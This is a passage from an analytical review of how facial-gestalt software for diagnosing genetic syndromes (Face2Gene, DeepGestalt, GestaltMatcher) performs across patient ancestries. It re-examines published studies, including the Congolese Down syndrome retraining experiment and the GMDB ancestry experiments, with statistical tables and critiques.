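The table includes an Italian study for comparison. In *First Italian experience using the automated craniofacial gestalt analysis on a cohort*, Pascolini, Calvani and Grammatico (2022) tested 19 children whom they describe as "Caucasian". Intervals are based on the number of people tested, which in some cases was reconstructed from percentages. Where the software version is unknown, the year shown is the year of publication.

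| Study | People tested | Syndromes | Software date | European comparison group | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, all conditions | 32 | Neurodevelopmental | 2026 | None | Top-10: 34% | 19–53% |
| South Africa, supported only | 18 | Neurodevelopmental | 2026 | None | Top-10: 61% | 36–83% |
| DDD-Africa | About 43 | Developmental | 2024 | None | Top-10: 35% | 21–51% |
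| Colombia | 19 | Down | 2021–2023 | 45 photographs: 100% | Top-1: 100% | 82–100% |
| Colombia | 9 | Noonan | 2021–2023 | 24 photographs: 100% | Top-1: 67% | 30–93% |
| Colombia | 11 | Morquio | 2021–2023 | None | Top-1: 0% | 0–28% |
| Colombia | 12 | Neurofibromatosis 1 | 2021–2023 | None | Top-1: 8% | 0–38% |
| Japan, all with a detected face | 70 | Mixed | 2019 | None | Top-10: 60% | 48–72% |
| Japan, supported only | 49 | 26 syndromes | 2019 | None | Top-10: 86% | 73–94% |
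| India | 51 | Mixed, recognizable faces | 2019 | None | Correct suggestion: 73% | 58–84% |
| Thailand | About 111 without Down | Down | 2017 | None | Specificity: 89% | 82–94% |
| Guangdong's own model | 456, half of them healthy | 35 syndromes | 2021 | None | Accuracy: 89% | 85–91% |
| Children's National's own model | 2,800, with and without syndromes | Mixed | 2021 | Not separated | Accuracy: 88% | Not given |
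| Italy, supported only | 19 | Mixed | Version 19.1.3 | All patients European | Correct suggestion: 84% | 60–97% |

### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how patients were diagnosed. Patients in the Indian cohort needed recognizable facial features as well as a proven diagnosis. In DDD-Africa, exome sequencing could find a genetic cause in patients without recognizable facial features. Sequencing therefore adds patients whom a face-based program is bound to miss. An African cohort diagnosed by sequencing and an Indian one chosen partly by appearance would give different results even if the software worked equally well for both ancestries.

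The share of patients with unsupported conditions also differed, at about 44% in the South African study and up to 30% in the Japanese one, but the South African group is small enough for chance to explain this. Coverage could still depend partly on ancestry, because syndromes from populations that upload few photographs are less likely to enter the training set. Studies miss this effect if they exclude unsupported conditions. If they include them, their accuracy figures combine the effect with poor recognition of supported conditions.

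Even among supported conditions, accuracy depends heavily on the mix of syndromes. In the Berlin benchmark, top-10 accuracy averaged 79% across syndromes, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Replacing a few patients who have easily recognized syndromes with patients who have harder ones could therefore produce an accuracy gap as large as the one between South Africa and Japan.

The same patient can get a different result at a different age. When Mishima and colleagues used the earliest available photograph of each of 34 people with Down syndrome, the software ranked the syndrome first every time. When they used photographs of 17 of these people taken at age 20 or older, it ranked the syndrome first for 14 and second for three. Pascolini and colleagues describe a child with a missing piece of chromosome 9 whom Face2Gene recognized at age nine but not at twelve. Counting that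 child as a failure gives 16 successes out of 19, and using the earlier photograph gives 17. An effect of age could therefore be mistaken for an effect of ancestry in populations where children wait longer to see a geneticist.

Researchers also differ in the photographs they accept. Pascolini and colleagues included only patients with good pictures and a syndrome the software supported, so their 84% is a poor estimate of performance in an ordinary Italian clinic. Hong and colleagues took three to ten pictures of each child and kept one that was clear. Such selection raises accuracy, so comparing a selected European group with an unselected African one would exaggerate any ancestry gap.

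The software kept changing. It supported 216 syndromes in 2018, and the Berlin team later counted 340 syndromes among DeepGestalt's suggestions. FDNA had retrained it after an early version missed most of the Congolese children with Down syndrome in Lumaka's study. The perfect score for Down syndrome in Colombia came years after that retraining, so the two results don't contradict each other. They also don't show that Colombian faces were always easier for the software, because nobody ran both groups through the same version.

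Chance accounts for some of the remaining difference. The most direct comparison in the table is between supported conditions in South Africa (11 of 18) and Japan (42 of 49), and an exact test gives a *P* of about 0.04. That would be modest evidence of a difference even with matched groups, and these groups did not match in syndromes, age and software version. The difference between South Africa (61%) and Italy (84%) is not statistically significant.

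### What it would take to isolate ancestry

Only the Colombian researchers tested a separate group of European patients, and they had to use published photographs. The other studies either compared their results with figures from earlier papers or made no comparison. There were few studies even counting those without a European comparison group. *Application of the Face2Gene tool* (Carrer, 2023) lists only six earlier studies of the software in groups of patients with different molecular diagnoses, including one from Turkey by Elmas and Gogus.

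A better study would take new photographs of patients from two populations, match the patients by syndrome and age, and run the photographs through one version of the software. It would need about 60 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 70%. Few clinics see 60 patients with the same rare syndrome, but the groups could include several syndromes as long as both groups had the same mix. The GMDB team has made comparisons within matched disorders, although few disorders had enough patients.

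Existing studies could also yield more than they have. Suppose that *a*(*s*) is the software's accuracy for European patients with syndrome *s*. For a cohort of *n* patients with syndromes *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the number of correct answers to expect if ancestry made no difference is

*a*(*s*₁) + *a*(*s*₂) + … + *a*(*s*ₙ)

If six of 18 children had syndromes that the software recognizes 95% of the time in Europeans, six had syndromes it recognizes 80% of the time, and six had syndromes it recognizes half the time, the expected number of correct answers would be 5.7 + 4.8 + 3 = 13.5, or 75%. Eleven correct answers, or 61%, would fall 14 percentage points below that, which is less than half of the 30-point gap with the developers' 91%.

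The Berlin team has already measured DeepGestalt's accuracy for each of 110 syndromes. These figures would be only a rough substitute for *a*(*s*), because not all of the team's patients were European and the ethnicity of about half is unknown. They would still be a fairer benchmark for the South African children than 91%. The calculation needs only the list of diagnoses and whether the software got each one right, so it requires no new photographs.

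## The Congolese Down syndrome experiment

In the same 2017 paper that reported the clinicians' ratings of Congolese children, Lumaka and colleagues ran African and European patients with Down syndrome through the same version of Face2Gene, together with African patients who did not have it. Most of the accuracy studies lacked this comparison. They then retrained the software on African photographs and tested everyone again. The headline result was a large gain in sensitivity, but false alarms rose even more.

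### How the team ran the test

The work took place between March and August 2015, more than two years before FDNA's developers published DeepGestalt. At the time, Face2Gene combined a method that analyzed each part of the face separately with one that analyzed the whole face. The public version listed ten syndromes, but Lumaka and colleagues could see up to 100 for each photograph, so they could tell where a missed diagnosis ranked.

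They used three test groups: 19 African patients with Down syndrome, aged about 2 to 17; 20 Flemish patients with Down syndrome, matched by age and sex; and 54 African patients with an intellectual disability but not Down syndrome. For retraining, they used 55 other African patients with Down syndrome and 55 without. The patients without the syndrome all came from the same Kinshasa study as the children the clinicians rated. Those with it came from Kinshasa, Lubumbashi, Kigali and Paris, and all had genetically confirmed diagnoses.

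The table shows where Down syndrome appeared in the software's list. The mean reciprocal rank in the last row is the average of 1/rank, which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.1 for tenth.

| Rank of Down syndrome | African with Down: before | After | African without Down: before | After | Flemish with Down: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 7 | 18 | 0 | 46 | 16 | 14 |
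| 11–20 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 21–30 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 31–40 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 41–50 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 51–60 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 61–70 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 71–80 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 81–90 | 1 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 91–100 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patients | 19 | 19 | 54 | 54 | 20 | 20 |
| Mean rank | 23 | 5.2 | 65.7 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 8.8 |
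| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.23 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

The "before" columns are good evidence of an ancestry gap. Face2Gene put Down syndrome in its first ten suggestions for 37% of the African patients with the syndrome and 80% of the Flemish ones. An exact test gives a *P* of about 0.01, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The syndrome, the patients' ages and the software version were the same in both groups. However, the photographs may have differed in quality because they came from different countries.

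After retraining, the top ten included Down syndrome for 18 of the 19 African patients who had it and for 46 of the 54 who did not.

### What a top-ten place was worth

Suppose a clinic treats a top-ten place as an alarm for Down syndrome, and 10% of the children it tests have the condition.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 7/19 = 36.8% | 18/19 = 94.7% |
| Share of others wrongly flagged | 0/54 = 0% | 46/54 = 85.2% |
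| Specificity | 100% | 14.8% |
| Likelihood ratio of an alarm | No finite value | 94.7 / 85.2 = 1.1 |
| Probability of Down syndrome after an alarm | 100% in this sample | 11% |
| Probability without an alarm | 6.6% | 3.8% |

After retraining, an alarm shifts the odds only from 1:9 to 1.1:9, so the doctor learns almost nothing from it. In the Kinshasa study that supplied most of the patients, about 15% had Down syndrome, and an alarm would have raised the probability to 16%.

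Before retraining, the software missed most African patients, but its alarms were informative. They look perfectly reliable partly because 54 people are too few to reveal an occasional false alarm. The true false-alarm rate could have been as high as 6.6%. Even then, the likelihood ratio would have been 5.6, and an alarm would have raised the probability of Down syndrome from 10% to 38%.

The 95% confidence interval for the retrained version's likelihood ratio runs from about 0.95 to 1.3. Even a ratio of 1.3 would raise the probability only from 10% to 13%, so the small sample does not excuse this version's poor performance in the same way.

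*Facial analysis technology for the detection of Down syndrome* (Porras, Bramble et al., 2021) cites an estimate that diagnosing Down syndrome in the Democratic Republic of the Congo costs $500, which most families there cannot afford. If a clinic saw 1,000 children, 100 of them with Down syndrome, and tested only those the software flagged, it would test 861 children and find 95 of the 100. It would avoid only 139 tests and would miss five children with the condition.

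One improvement was that children whose top ten did not include Down syndrome had a 3.8% chance of having it, down from 6.6%. But only about one child in seven would get this result.

### Did the software still recognize Down syndrome?

A top-ten place only puts a syndrome on a list for a doctor to review, and doctors can dismiss many wrong suggestions of Down syndrome by examining the child. They may also pay more attention to the first suggestion than to the tenth. Lumaka and colleagues reported mean reciprocal ranks, which give more weight to higher places. After retraining, the mean was still higher for African patients with Down syndrome (0.88) than for those without it (0.42).

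The paper does not directly report how often the software ranked Down syndrome first, but these averages narrow it down. Among the 19 patients with the syndrome, it ranked in the top ten for 18 and far lower for the other, so a mean reciprocal rank of 0.88 is possible only if it came first for exactly 16. For the 54 patients without the syndrome, the mean rank and mean reciprocal rank together imply that it came first for between 7 and 19. A doctor who counted only first place as an alarm would have had a sensitivity of 84% and a false-alarm rate between 13% and 35%. The likelihood ratio would be between 2.4 and 6.5, well above 1.1, so the retrained software could still tell the two groups apart.

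It is much less clear that retraining improved the software's ability to distinguish African patients with Down syndrome from those without it. Before retraining, Down syndrome was among the first 40 suggestions for 16 of the 19 African patients who had it and 12 of the 54 who did not. That sensitivity (84%) is the same as for first place after retraining, and the false-alarm rate (22%) is within the range for first place after retraining. A doctor who read the first 30 suggestions on the old list would have identified 14 of the 19 (74%) and wrongly flagged 5 of the 54 (9%). So the old software ranked Down syndrome higher for most African patients who had it than for most who did not, but too low for users of the public version to see, because it showed only ten suggestions.

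On this reading, most of the gain from 7 to 18 could have come from ranking Down syndrome higher for African patients in general, though the data don't rule out some improvement in recognition as well. Lumaka and colleagues could have settled the matter by publishing each patient's exact ranks, or by plotting sensitivity against false alarms at every cutoff, before and after.

### Why the false alarms rose

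Lumaka and colleagues noticed the problem. The new training photographs included many Africans with Down syndrome (DS) but did not represent Africans with other syndromes or unaffected Africans. They suspect this "created a bias towards DS for all patients from this ethnic group". They expect the software to improve as doctors upload more African patients with other known diagnoses.

The way the software worked may explain why training it on Africans without Down syndrome, who made up half of the new patients, did not make it more selective in suggesting Down syndrome. Lumaka and colleagues write that retraining built one typical template for Africans with Down syndrome and another for Africans without it. But the list that doctors see contains only named syndromes, so "without Down syndrome" could not appear on it. When the software ranked a new African face, Down syndrome probably had a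 template made from African faces, while the other syndromes had templates made mostly from European ones. That template could then be the closest match for almost any African child, whatever the child's condition.

This is a shortcut in the sense used earlier, because signs of African ancestry had come to predict Down syndrome among the named diagnoses. The paper's explanation is compatible with this one, since the shortcut is a rule that the software could learn because of the missing data. But the two explanations suggest different precautions. If missing data were the only problem, a developer would collect more photographs and expect the errors to fade. A developer worried about a shortcut would also test the software on African patients with other syndromes, such as Noonan syndrome, and check whether Down syndrome keeps appearing in the results.

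Two details fit an ancestry shortcut better than the alternatives. After retraining, two fewer Flemish patients had Down syndrome in their top ten, and their mean reciprocal rank barely changed. If retraining had simply raised the score for Down syndrome in everyone, it should have ranked higher for them too. A shortcut based on the clinic or camera is also unlikely. All the African patients without Down syndrome came from the Kinshasa study, so a program that had learned to recognize that study's photographs should have raised fewer false alarms for them.

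The software may instead have suggested Down syndrome too often because half of the African training patients had it, compared with about 15% in the Kinshasa study. This would be a more benign problem, since adjusting the scores for the true frequency could remove many false alarms without new photographs. The experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from the shortcut because Lumaka and colleagues did not vary the proportion of patients with Down syndrome. They also had no Flemish patients without the syndrome, who would have shown directly whether the false alarms were confined to Africans.

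Lumaka and colleagues also state that retraining caused no "degradation" in other ethnic groups. The fall from 16 to 14 of the 20 Flemish patients could easily be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real loss. A result of 14 out of 20 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 46% to 88%.

### How far the result applies today

The experiment shows what one round of retraining did to a 2015 program. It does not establish DeepGestalt's false-alarm rate, because DeepGestalt uses different methods and, according to Gurovich and colleagues, the company retrains it periodically. Lumaka and colleagues also note that they tested no newborns, although early diagnosis matters most for the care of a child with Down syndrome.

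Later results are encouraging but don't show whether FDNA had solved the problem. The perfect score for Down syndrome in Colombia came from a newer version of the software, but Echeverry-Quiceno and colleagues ran only the patients' photographs through Face2Gene. The retrained program of 2015 would also have done well on such a test. The researchers could also have counted how often the software suggested Down syndrome for the unaffected Colombians whose faces they measured.

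A Congolese study that included several of Lumaka's co-authors did use a comparison group. In *Usefulness of automated image analysis for recognition of the fragile X syndrome gestalt*, Lubala, Kayembe-Kitenge, Mubungu and colleagues tested a later version of Face2Gene's technology on 14 Congolese patients with fragile X syndrome, an inherited cause of intellectual disability, and 142 Congolese people whose disability had other causes. The AUC was 0.955, and 0.986 against Down syndrome. A bias towards fragile X in every Congolese face could not have produced these values, because high scores in the comparison group lower the AUC. But this was a two-way test, so it avoided the competition among hundreds of named syndromes that probably caused the problem in 2015.

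### What later papers repeat

Someone who reads only the abstract could easily miss the loss of specificity. The abstract by Lumaka and colleagues reports the rise from 36.8% to 94.7% and concludes that training improved sensitivity, but it gives no figures for the patients without Down syndrome. It ends by suggesting that training "may increase the detection specificity" for an ethnic group, although specificity by the top-ten measure had fallen from 100% to 15%. Perhaps the authors used "specificity" loosely. The body of the paper reports the false alarms in both the text and a table. Two of the authors sat on FDNA's scientific advisory board, and the company's staff helped with the evaluation.

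In their 2023 review of facial analysis in diverse populations, Kruszka and Tekendo-Ngongang cite the experiment to show the harm done when training data do not match the people tested. They report the gain but not the 46 false alarms. They also misprint the starting figure as 38.6%, which is impossible for 19 patients, since seven successes make 36.8% and eight make 42.1%. They call the share of patients for whom Down syndrome appeared among the software's ten suggestions a "diagnostic rate" and then a "diagnostic yield", as if the software had diagnosed 18 of the 19 patients. They also say the program used convolutional neural networks, as DeepGestalt does. Lumaka and colleagues do not describe it that way, and refer readers to an earlier paper on Cornelia de Lange syndrome for the method. Gurovich and colleagues discuss that paper in their survey of the field but do not list it among those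 that used such networks.

Porras and colleagues cite a different figure from the same experiment, reporting that after training, Down syndrome was on average the fifth most likely syndrome for African patients who had it. This matches the mean rank of 5.2, but they leave out the mean rank of 9.4 for patients who did not have it. They note that the experiment made no comparison with unaffected people, and their own study, also in Kinshasa, includes one.

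Researchers photographed 66 children with confirmed Down syndrome and 66 unaffected children, and compared three classifiers that separate the two groups. The first was the worldwide classifier from Kruszka's study of Down syndrome. The second came from the same study but was trained only on people of African descent, none of them Congolese. The third was a new classifier trained in Kinshasa.

| Classifier trained on | Down syndrome recognized | Unaffected children wrongly flagged | Likelihood ratio |
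|---|---|---|---|
| People worldwide | 63 of 66 | 29 of 66 | 2.2 |
| People of African descent | 59 of 66 | 23 of 66 | 2.6 |
| Children in Kinshasa | 63 of 66 | 8 of 66 | 7.9 |

The comparison somewhat favors the local classifier. Porras and colleagues chose its cutoff to maximize accuracy on these same children, and the unaffected children were on average two and a half years younger than the patients. A better cutoff might have reduced the worldwide classifier's false alarms. Still, that classifier's specificity fell from 92% in Kruszka's original test to 56% in Kinshasa. The two classifiers had the same sensitivity, so testing them on the 66 patients alone would have shown no difference.

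## Experiments that vary the ancestry of training and reference images

The classifier trained in Kinshasa raised fewer false alarms there than the two trained elsewhere, but it only had to recognize one syndrome. Lesmann and colleagues tested whether photographs from underrepresented populations also help software that chooses among hundreds of disorders. They ran two experiments with GestaltMatcher and the 2024 version of GMDB, in which two thirds of patients with known ancestry are European. One changed the ancestry of the training images, and the other changed the ancestry of the gallery of reference images. Before running them, they compared the existing software's accuracy across ancestry groups, but the first figures were misleading.

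### Why African patients first seemed easier to diagnose

The test set had 882 images that the network had not seen in training. The first suggestion was correct for 62.07% of the African images and 55.45% of the European ones, so the software seemed to work better for Africans. But when Lesmann and colleagues counted only the six disorders that both groups had in the test set, Europeans led by 16.96 percentage points. The percentages translate into these counts:

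| | Six shared disorders | All other disorders | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 9 of 14 (64%) | 9 of 15 (60%) | 18 of 29 (62%) |
| European | 26 of 32 (81%) | 264 of 491 (54%) | 290 of 523 (55%) |

The different mix of disorders in the two groups explains the reversal. The six shared disorders were easy to recognize, at least in Europeans, and they made up almost half of the African images but only 6% of the European ones. The other 491 European images covered many more disorders, including very rare ones that the software recognizes poorly. The 60% and 54% in the middle column can't be compared, because they come from entirely different disorders.

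The matched comparison is fairer but very small. An exact test comparing 9 of 14 with 26 of 32 gives a *P* of about 0.27, so chance could easily produce this gap. A study would need roughly 105 images per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. The groups cover the same six disorders, but the proportions could differ, and most of the African images could show the hardest of the six. The team also didn't match the patients by age. Across the whole test set, top-5 accuracy was 83% for children aged five to nine and 72% for patients aged ten or older, a difference about as large as the 11-point top-5 gap between Europeans and Africans.

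The comparisons with other groups are just as inconclusive. On 36 disorders shared by Asians and Europeans, top-1 accuracy was 58% for 83 Asian images and 65% for 139 European images (*P* of about 0.3). On 20 disorders shared by Europeans and the group labeled "Others", accuracy was 70% for Europeans and 81% for "Others". Lesmann and colleagues suggest that the Latin Americans in this group look relatively similar to Europeans, which could explain equal accuracy but not the higher accuracy for "Others".

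### The same number of photographs with a different ancestry mix

The training experiment avoids the problem of case mix by testing two models on the same patients. Lesmann and colleagues started with about 3,139 images of Europeans and added about 1,568 more, either of Europeans or of patients with other ancestries, for a total of about 4,707 in each set. They kept the mix of disorders the same and trained the same kind of network on each set. They ran the procedure five times with new random draws.

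Averaged over 13 ancestry groups, top-1 accuracy was 49.65% after European-only training and 66.90% after mixed training. The paper's text reports that top-5 accuracy rose from 69.95% to 81.24%, but its table gives the European-only figure as 67.95%, which matches the average of the 13 groups. The top-5 gain was therefore 13.29 points, slightly more than the 11.29 in the abstract.

The table shows average top-1 accuracy over the five draws.

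| Ancestry group | Images in mixed training set | Test images | European-only training | Mixed training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European | 3,139 | 445 | 56% | 52% | −4 |
| East Asian | 283 | 31 | 38% | 56% | +18 |
| Middle Eastern or West Asian | 211 | 30 | 36% | 47% | +11 |
| Latin American or Hispanic | 258 | 28 | 66% | 69% | +3 |
| South Asian | 200 | 19 | 54% | 72% | +18 |
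| Sub-Saharan African | 119 | 18 | 29% | 54% | +25 |
| Other Asian | 171 | 16 | 42% | 65% | +23 |
| Native American | 63 | 15 | 84% | 85% | +1 |
| North African | 65 | 7 | 43% | 80% | +37 |
| Other African | 53 | 6 | 56% | 73% | +17 |
| Others | 55 | 6 | 59% | 69% | +10 |
| Southeast Asian | 51 | 5 | 24% | 72% | +48 |
| African American | 38 | 4 | 59% | 77% | +18 |

Accuracy improved for all twelve non-European groups, which is unlikely to be luck, even though most of the groups were tiny. After European-only training, the network ranked the right disorder first for 29% of the sub-Saharan patients. After mixed training, a network of the same design did so for 54% of the same patients. Their faces must have contained signs that the first network had not learned to use, which helps explain the earlier failures and means that at least part of the lost accuracy was avoidable.

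The size of the average gain depends heavily on how the groups are weighted. Lesmann and colleagues gave each group equal weight, so five Southeast Asian images counted as much as 445 European ones. One more correct answer among those five would raise the average by 1.4 points. The Southeast Asian and North African groups, with about 13 test images between them, account for 6.5 of the 17 points gained.

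If every image counts equally instead, top-1 accuracy rises only from 53.8% to 55.7%. In a typical draw, mixed training gave about 29 more correct answers for non-European patients and 17 fewer for Europeans. A developer who looked only at the average over all images might have decided that the mixed photographs made little difference.

With fewer non-European patients in the test, that developer would have chosen the wrong model. Taken together, the non-European images gained 15.6 points and the European images lost 3.8. If *b* is the non-European share of a test set, mixed training has the better average only when

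15.6*b* > 3.8(1 − *b*)

which means when *b* is above about 20%. The share here was 30%. In the photographs from medical publications on which Gurovich and colleagues tested DeepGestalt, only 4% of the people with a recorded ethnicity were not "Caucasian". If the accuracy of each group carried over to a test set like that, European-only training would win by about three points. This is the conflict between rules S and T, with measured accuracies in place of invented ones.

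### What it cost European patients

Lesmann and colleagues write in their abstract that the improvement came "without decreasing the performance on European patients". In their results, however, accuracy for these patients fell by 3.82 points in top-1 and 3.61 in top-5, declines they call marginal in the body of the paper. The top-1 decline is probably real, since it is larger than the typical variation between draws (about 2.3 points).

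It is also to be expected, because the mixed training set had a third fewer European images. The experiment measured the effect of replacing European photographs with others, whereas a real database would usually keep the old photographs and add new ones. Adding photographs might not worsen results for Europeans, but testing that would require a third model trained on all the images. The abstract's claim may be right for a growing database, but this experiment doesn't support it.

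### Could the gains come from something else?

Retraining on Congolese patients had made Face2Gene suggest Down syndrome for almost every African child. The same fault is less likely here because the test covered many disorders, and a network that suggested one disorder for every sub-Saharan face would have missed the patients with any other.

A milder version remains possible, in which the network learned from only 119 sub-Saharan training images that such faces usually come with one of a few disorders. Narrowing the choice to those disorders would raise accuracy in a test drawn from the same collection, but it would fail for an African patient with any other disorder. The team could check for this by counting how often the model suggested each disorder for sub-Saharan patients who did not have it.

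The source of the photographs could also account for some of the gain. No patient appeared in both the training and test sets, but patients from the same clinic could. Since most of GMDB's sub-Saharan cases came from micro-publications, a few clinics may have supplied many of the photographs, taken with the same cameras and lighting. Testing only on clinics left out of training would show how much of the gain carries over to a new clinic.

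The paper's methods section also doesn't state which gallery the two models used. If each searched its own training images, the mixed model's training set and gallery were both more varied, and the 17 points combine the two effects.

### Adding faces to the gallery

In the second experiment, Lesmann and colleagues kept the network fixed and changed only the gallery. They began with 4,911 European images and added the others in steps of 10%, up to a total of 8,794. They repeated this ten times with different random samples of patients. As the gallery grew, top-1 accuracy rose clearly for the non-European groups and stayed the same for Europeans.

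A more varied gallery can help because GestaltMatcher ranks each disorder by the distance from the patient's image to the nearest gallery image of that disorder. Suppose a Nigerian child has disorder A, and the nearest image of A is from a European patient at a distance of 0.80. If an image of a Nigerian patient with disorder B is at 0.75, B ranks above A. Adding an image of a Nigerian patient with A at 0.60 corrects the ranking.

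But it could also create a new error. Another Nigerian child might have disorder C, with the nearest C patient at a distance of 0.78. If the new patient with A is at 0.74 from this child, mainly because the two share an ancestry, A now ranks above C, the correct diagnosis. The rise in overall accuracy means corrections outnumbered new errors, but we can't tell from it how many new errors occurred or which disorders they affected.

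Researchers can measure how much closer a network places two faces when the patients share an ancestry. Hustinx, Kaffiné and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Level Evidence Aggregation for Robust Facial Phenotype Retrieval*, calculated distances between pairs of gallery images. The average was 0.966 for two patients with different disorders, 0.746 for two with the same disorder if the network had trained on that disorder, and 0.799 if it had not. Sorting the pairs by ancestry as well would show whether two African patients with different disorders are closer together than an African and a European patient with the same disorder. If they are, adding a few African patients to the gallery could do harm as well as good.

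Some of the improvement may have had little to do with facial similarity. If a disorder had no European patient in the gallery, the software could not suggest it until another patient with the disorder was added. The added images also probably included people of unknown ancestry, because they make up 44% of the full gallery, while patients known to be non-European account for only about 28% of GMDB. But the larger gallery did not improve results for Europeans, which suggests that the number of images alone did not cause the improvement.

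This is still the most practical result for a hospital that can't retrain the software, because its doctors could add images of their own diagnosed patients to the gallery. But the network in the experiment had already trained on patients of several ancestries, so the result doesn't show whether a varied gallery would make up for training only on Europeans.

### One model for everyone or one for each population

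Developers could also train a separate model for each population. Porras and colleagues compared the two approaches on a narrow task, distinguishing 161 patients with Noonan syndrome from 286 with Williams-Beuren syndrome. Both kinds of model used facial measurements and a support vector machine.

| | Patients | One model for everyone | Separate models | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 63 | 87.30% | 93.65% | 0.36 |
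| Asian | 66 | 84.85% | 87.88% | 0.80 |
| European ("Caucasian") | 161 | 83.23% | 91.30% | 0.04 |
| Latin American | 157 | 86.62% | 89.17% | 0.73 |
| All | 447 | 85.68% | 90.38% | 0.02 |

The separate models did better than the single model in every group, as they had in Kruszka's study of Williams-Beuren syndrome. But the gain was largest for Europeans, with 13 more correct answers, compared with four each for Africans and Latin Americans and two for Asians. The single model also had no obvious bias against the smaller groups, since its lowest score was for Europeans. That comparison is unreliable, though, because a program that always answered "Williams-Beuren" would be right for 75% of the Europeans and 44% of the Africans.

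As in Kruszka's studies, Porras and colleagues chose the number of facial features using the same leave-one-out tests they used to measure accuracy. This probably inflates the measured accuracy of the separate models, because some settings score well by chance, and chance has a larger effect in small samples.

To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose every setting has a true accuracy of 85%. With 63 patients, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, and the best of five independent attempts would be 5.2 points too high on average. With 447 patients, the best of five would be only 2.0 points too high. The difference of 3.2 points is about half of the 6.35-point advantage of the separate model for Africans.

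The real bias is probably smaller, because results with 10 and 11 features are far from independent and the team chose the number at which performance leveled off, not the one with the highest score. The bias is also unlikely to account for the whole 8-point gain for Europeans, who had a larger sample. A separate model also has fewer patients to learn from, which should lower its accuracy. A cleaner test would be to reselect the features without each held-out patient, or to compare both approaches on new patients.

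Even if separate models are better for this task, they would be hard to build for hundreds of disorders. The mixed training set in the GMDB experiment had 119 sub-Saharan images for up to 275 disorders, so a network trained on those images alone would have no examples of most disorders. In the shared model, training on the same 119 images together with images from other groups was associated with a gain of 25 points.

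The boundaries between populations are also unclear. Porras and colleagues grouped patients from China, India and Malaysia as "Asian" and suggest that this variety made features specific to the group harder to find. Smaller groups don't solve the problem. *Fostering equity in precision health through diverse 3D facial data*, which favors ancestry-specific analysis, cites a study of 2,379 Han Chinese people that found regional differences in facial shape. The paper also cites a study in which the nose was a quarter as wide as the face in 51.5% of Chinese adults and 36.9% of white North Americans. Because groups overlap in this way, you can't infer much about any one person from a group average.

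A compromise is to use one model for all patients but compare each patient's measurements with those of healthy people of similar ancestry. *FaceKit*, the measuring tool from Philadelphia, instead comes with a single pooled reference. Its developers sampled 2,051 ordinary faces from three ancestry groups and kept the 886 that were sufficiently frontal. A pooled reference is more varied than a European one, but it can still hide a clinical sign.

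The mouth widths from the Williams-Beuren study show how a reference of mixed ancestry can make a patient's features look less unusual. A reference made of equal numbers of healthy Europeans and healthy Asians would have an average of about 0.366 and a standard deviation of 0.077. The average Asian patient, at 0.397, would have a *z*-score of 0.4 against this reference, compared with 0.9 against healthy Asians alone. The average healthy European would also score 0.4, so the patient's wide mouth would look no more unusual than a healthy European's. Users of *FaceKit* can avoid this by supplying their own control photographs, if they have them.

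### Newer methods and what their developers tested

Since these experiments, researchers have tried to improve the software in several other ways. Most have reported only overall accuracy or accuracy by disorder.

*Accurate and Private Diagnosis of Rare Genetic Syndromes from Facial Images* reports that newer networks improved GestaltMatcher's accuracy. But the ancestry of the photographs still mattered with these networks, since Lesmann and colleagues used them and got 29% accuracy for sub-Saharan patients after European-only training. They did not run the older network on the same images, so it is unknown whether the newer one narrowed the gap.

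**Better ranking.** The 2026 method of Hustinx and colleagues gives a disorder's average position three times as much weight as its nearest image:

distance = 0.75 × distance to average + 0.25 × distance to nearest image

Among patients whose disorders were in the training set, the full method improved the rank of the right diagnosis for 33% and worsened it for 11%. The paper does not break these figures down by ancestry. That breakdown would be useful because if most gallery patients with a disorder are European, their average will lie among European faces.

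Suppose an African patient with disorder A is at a distance of 0.60 from the only African in the gallery who has it, but 0.90 from the disorder's average. The corresponding distances for disorder B are 0.75 and 0.80. The old method ranks A first. The new method gives A a distance of 0.825 and B a distance of 0.788, so it ranks B above A. For such patients, the new method could undo part of the benefit of a more varied gallery. However, its gains were largest for disorders with few gallery images, so it may also help some patients from neglected groups. Only testing each ancestry group separately can show which effect is larger.

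Image generators can produce any number of synthetic faces where real photographs of patients are scarce. *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added up to 1,727 synthetic faces to 1,289 real ones from ten disorders. The top-1 accuracy of a GestaltMatcher network rose from 89.2% to at most 90.2%, about as much as it varied between training runs. The accuracy of GestaltMML, which uses text as well as photographs, rose from 68.8% to 74.3% overall but fell for three of the ten disorders.

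Liao and colleagues used the same images to choose the best version of each model and to report its accuracy. They also acknowledge that their checks for duplicates do not prove the test images were independent of those used to train the generator. Both problems could inflate the results.

Feng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data Alone is Enough?*, trained networks only on synthetic faces for 103 conditions and tested them on real patients. One network had a higher top-1 accuracy than when trained on real photographs (13.3% against 9.9%), and another had a lower one (11.5% against 15.9%). For most networks, accuracy peaked with 8,000 synthetic images and fell with 10,000.

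Neither team reported accuracy by ancestry, and their methods give little reason to expect an ancestry gap to close. The generator in *FaceKit* takes a disorder as input but not an ancestry, so its output will probably follow the mix of ancestries in GMDB. Feng and colleagues ranked synthetic faces by similarity to the typical real patient and used the most similar first. If the typical patient in a collection is European, that ranking would favor European-looking faces.

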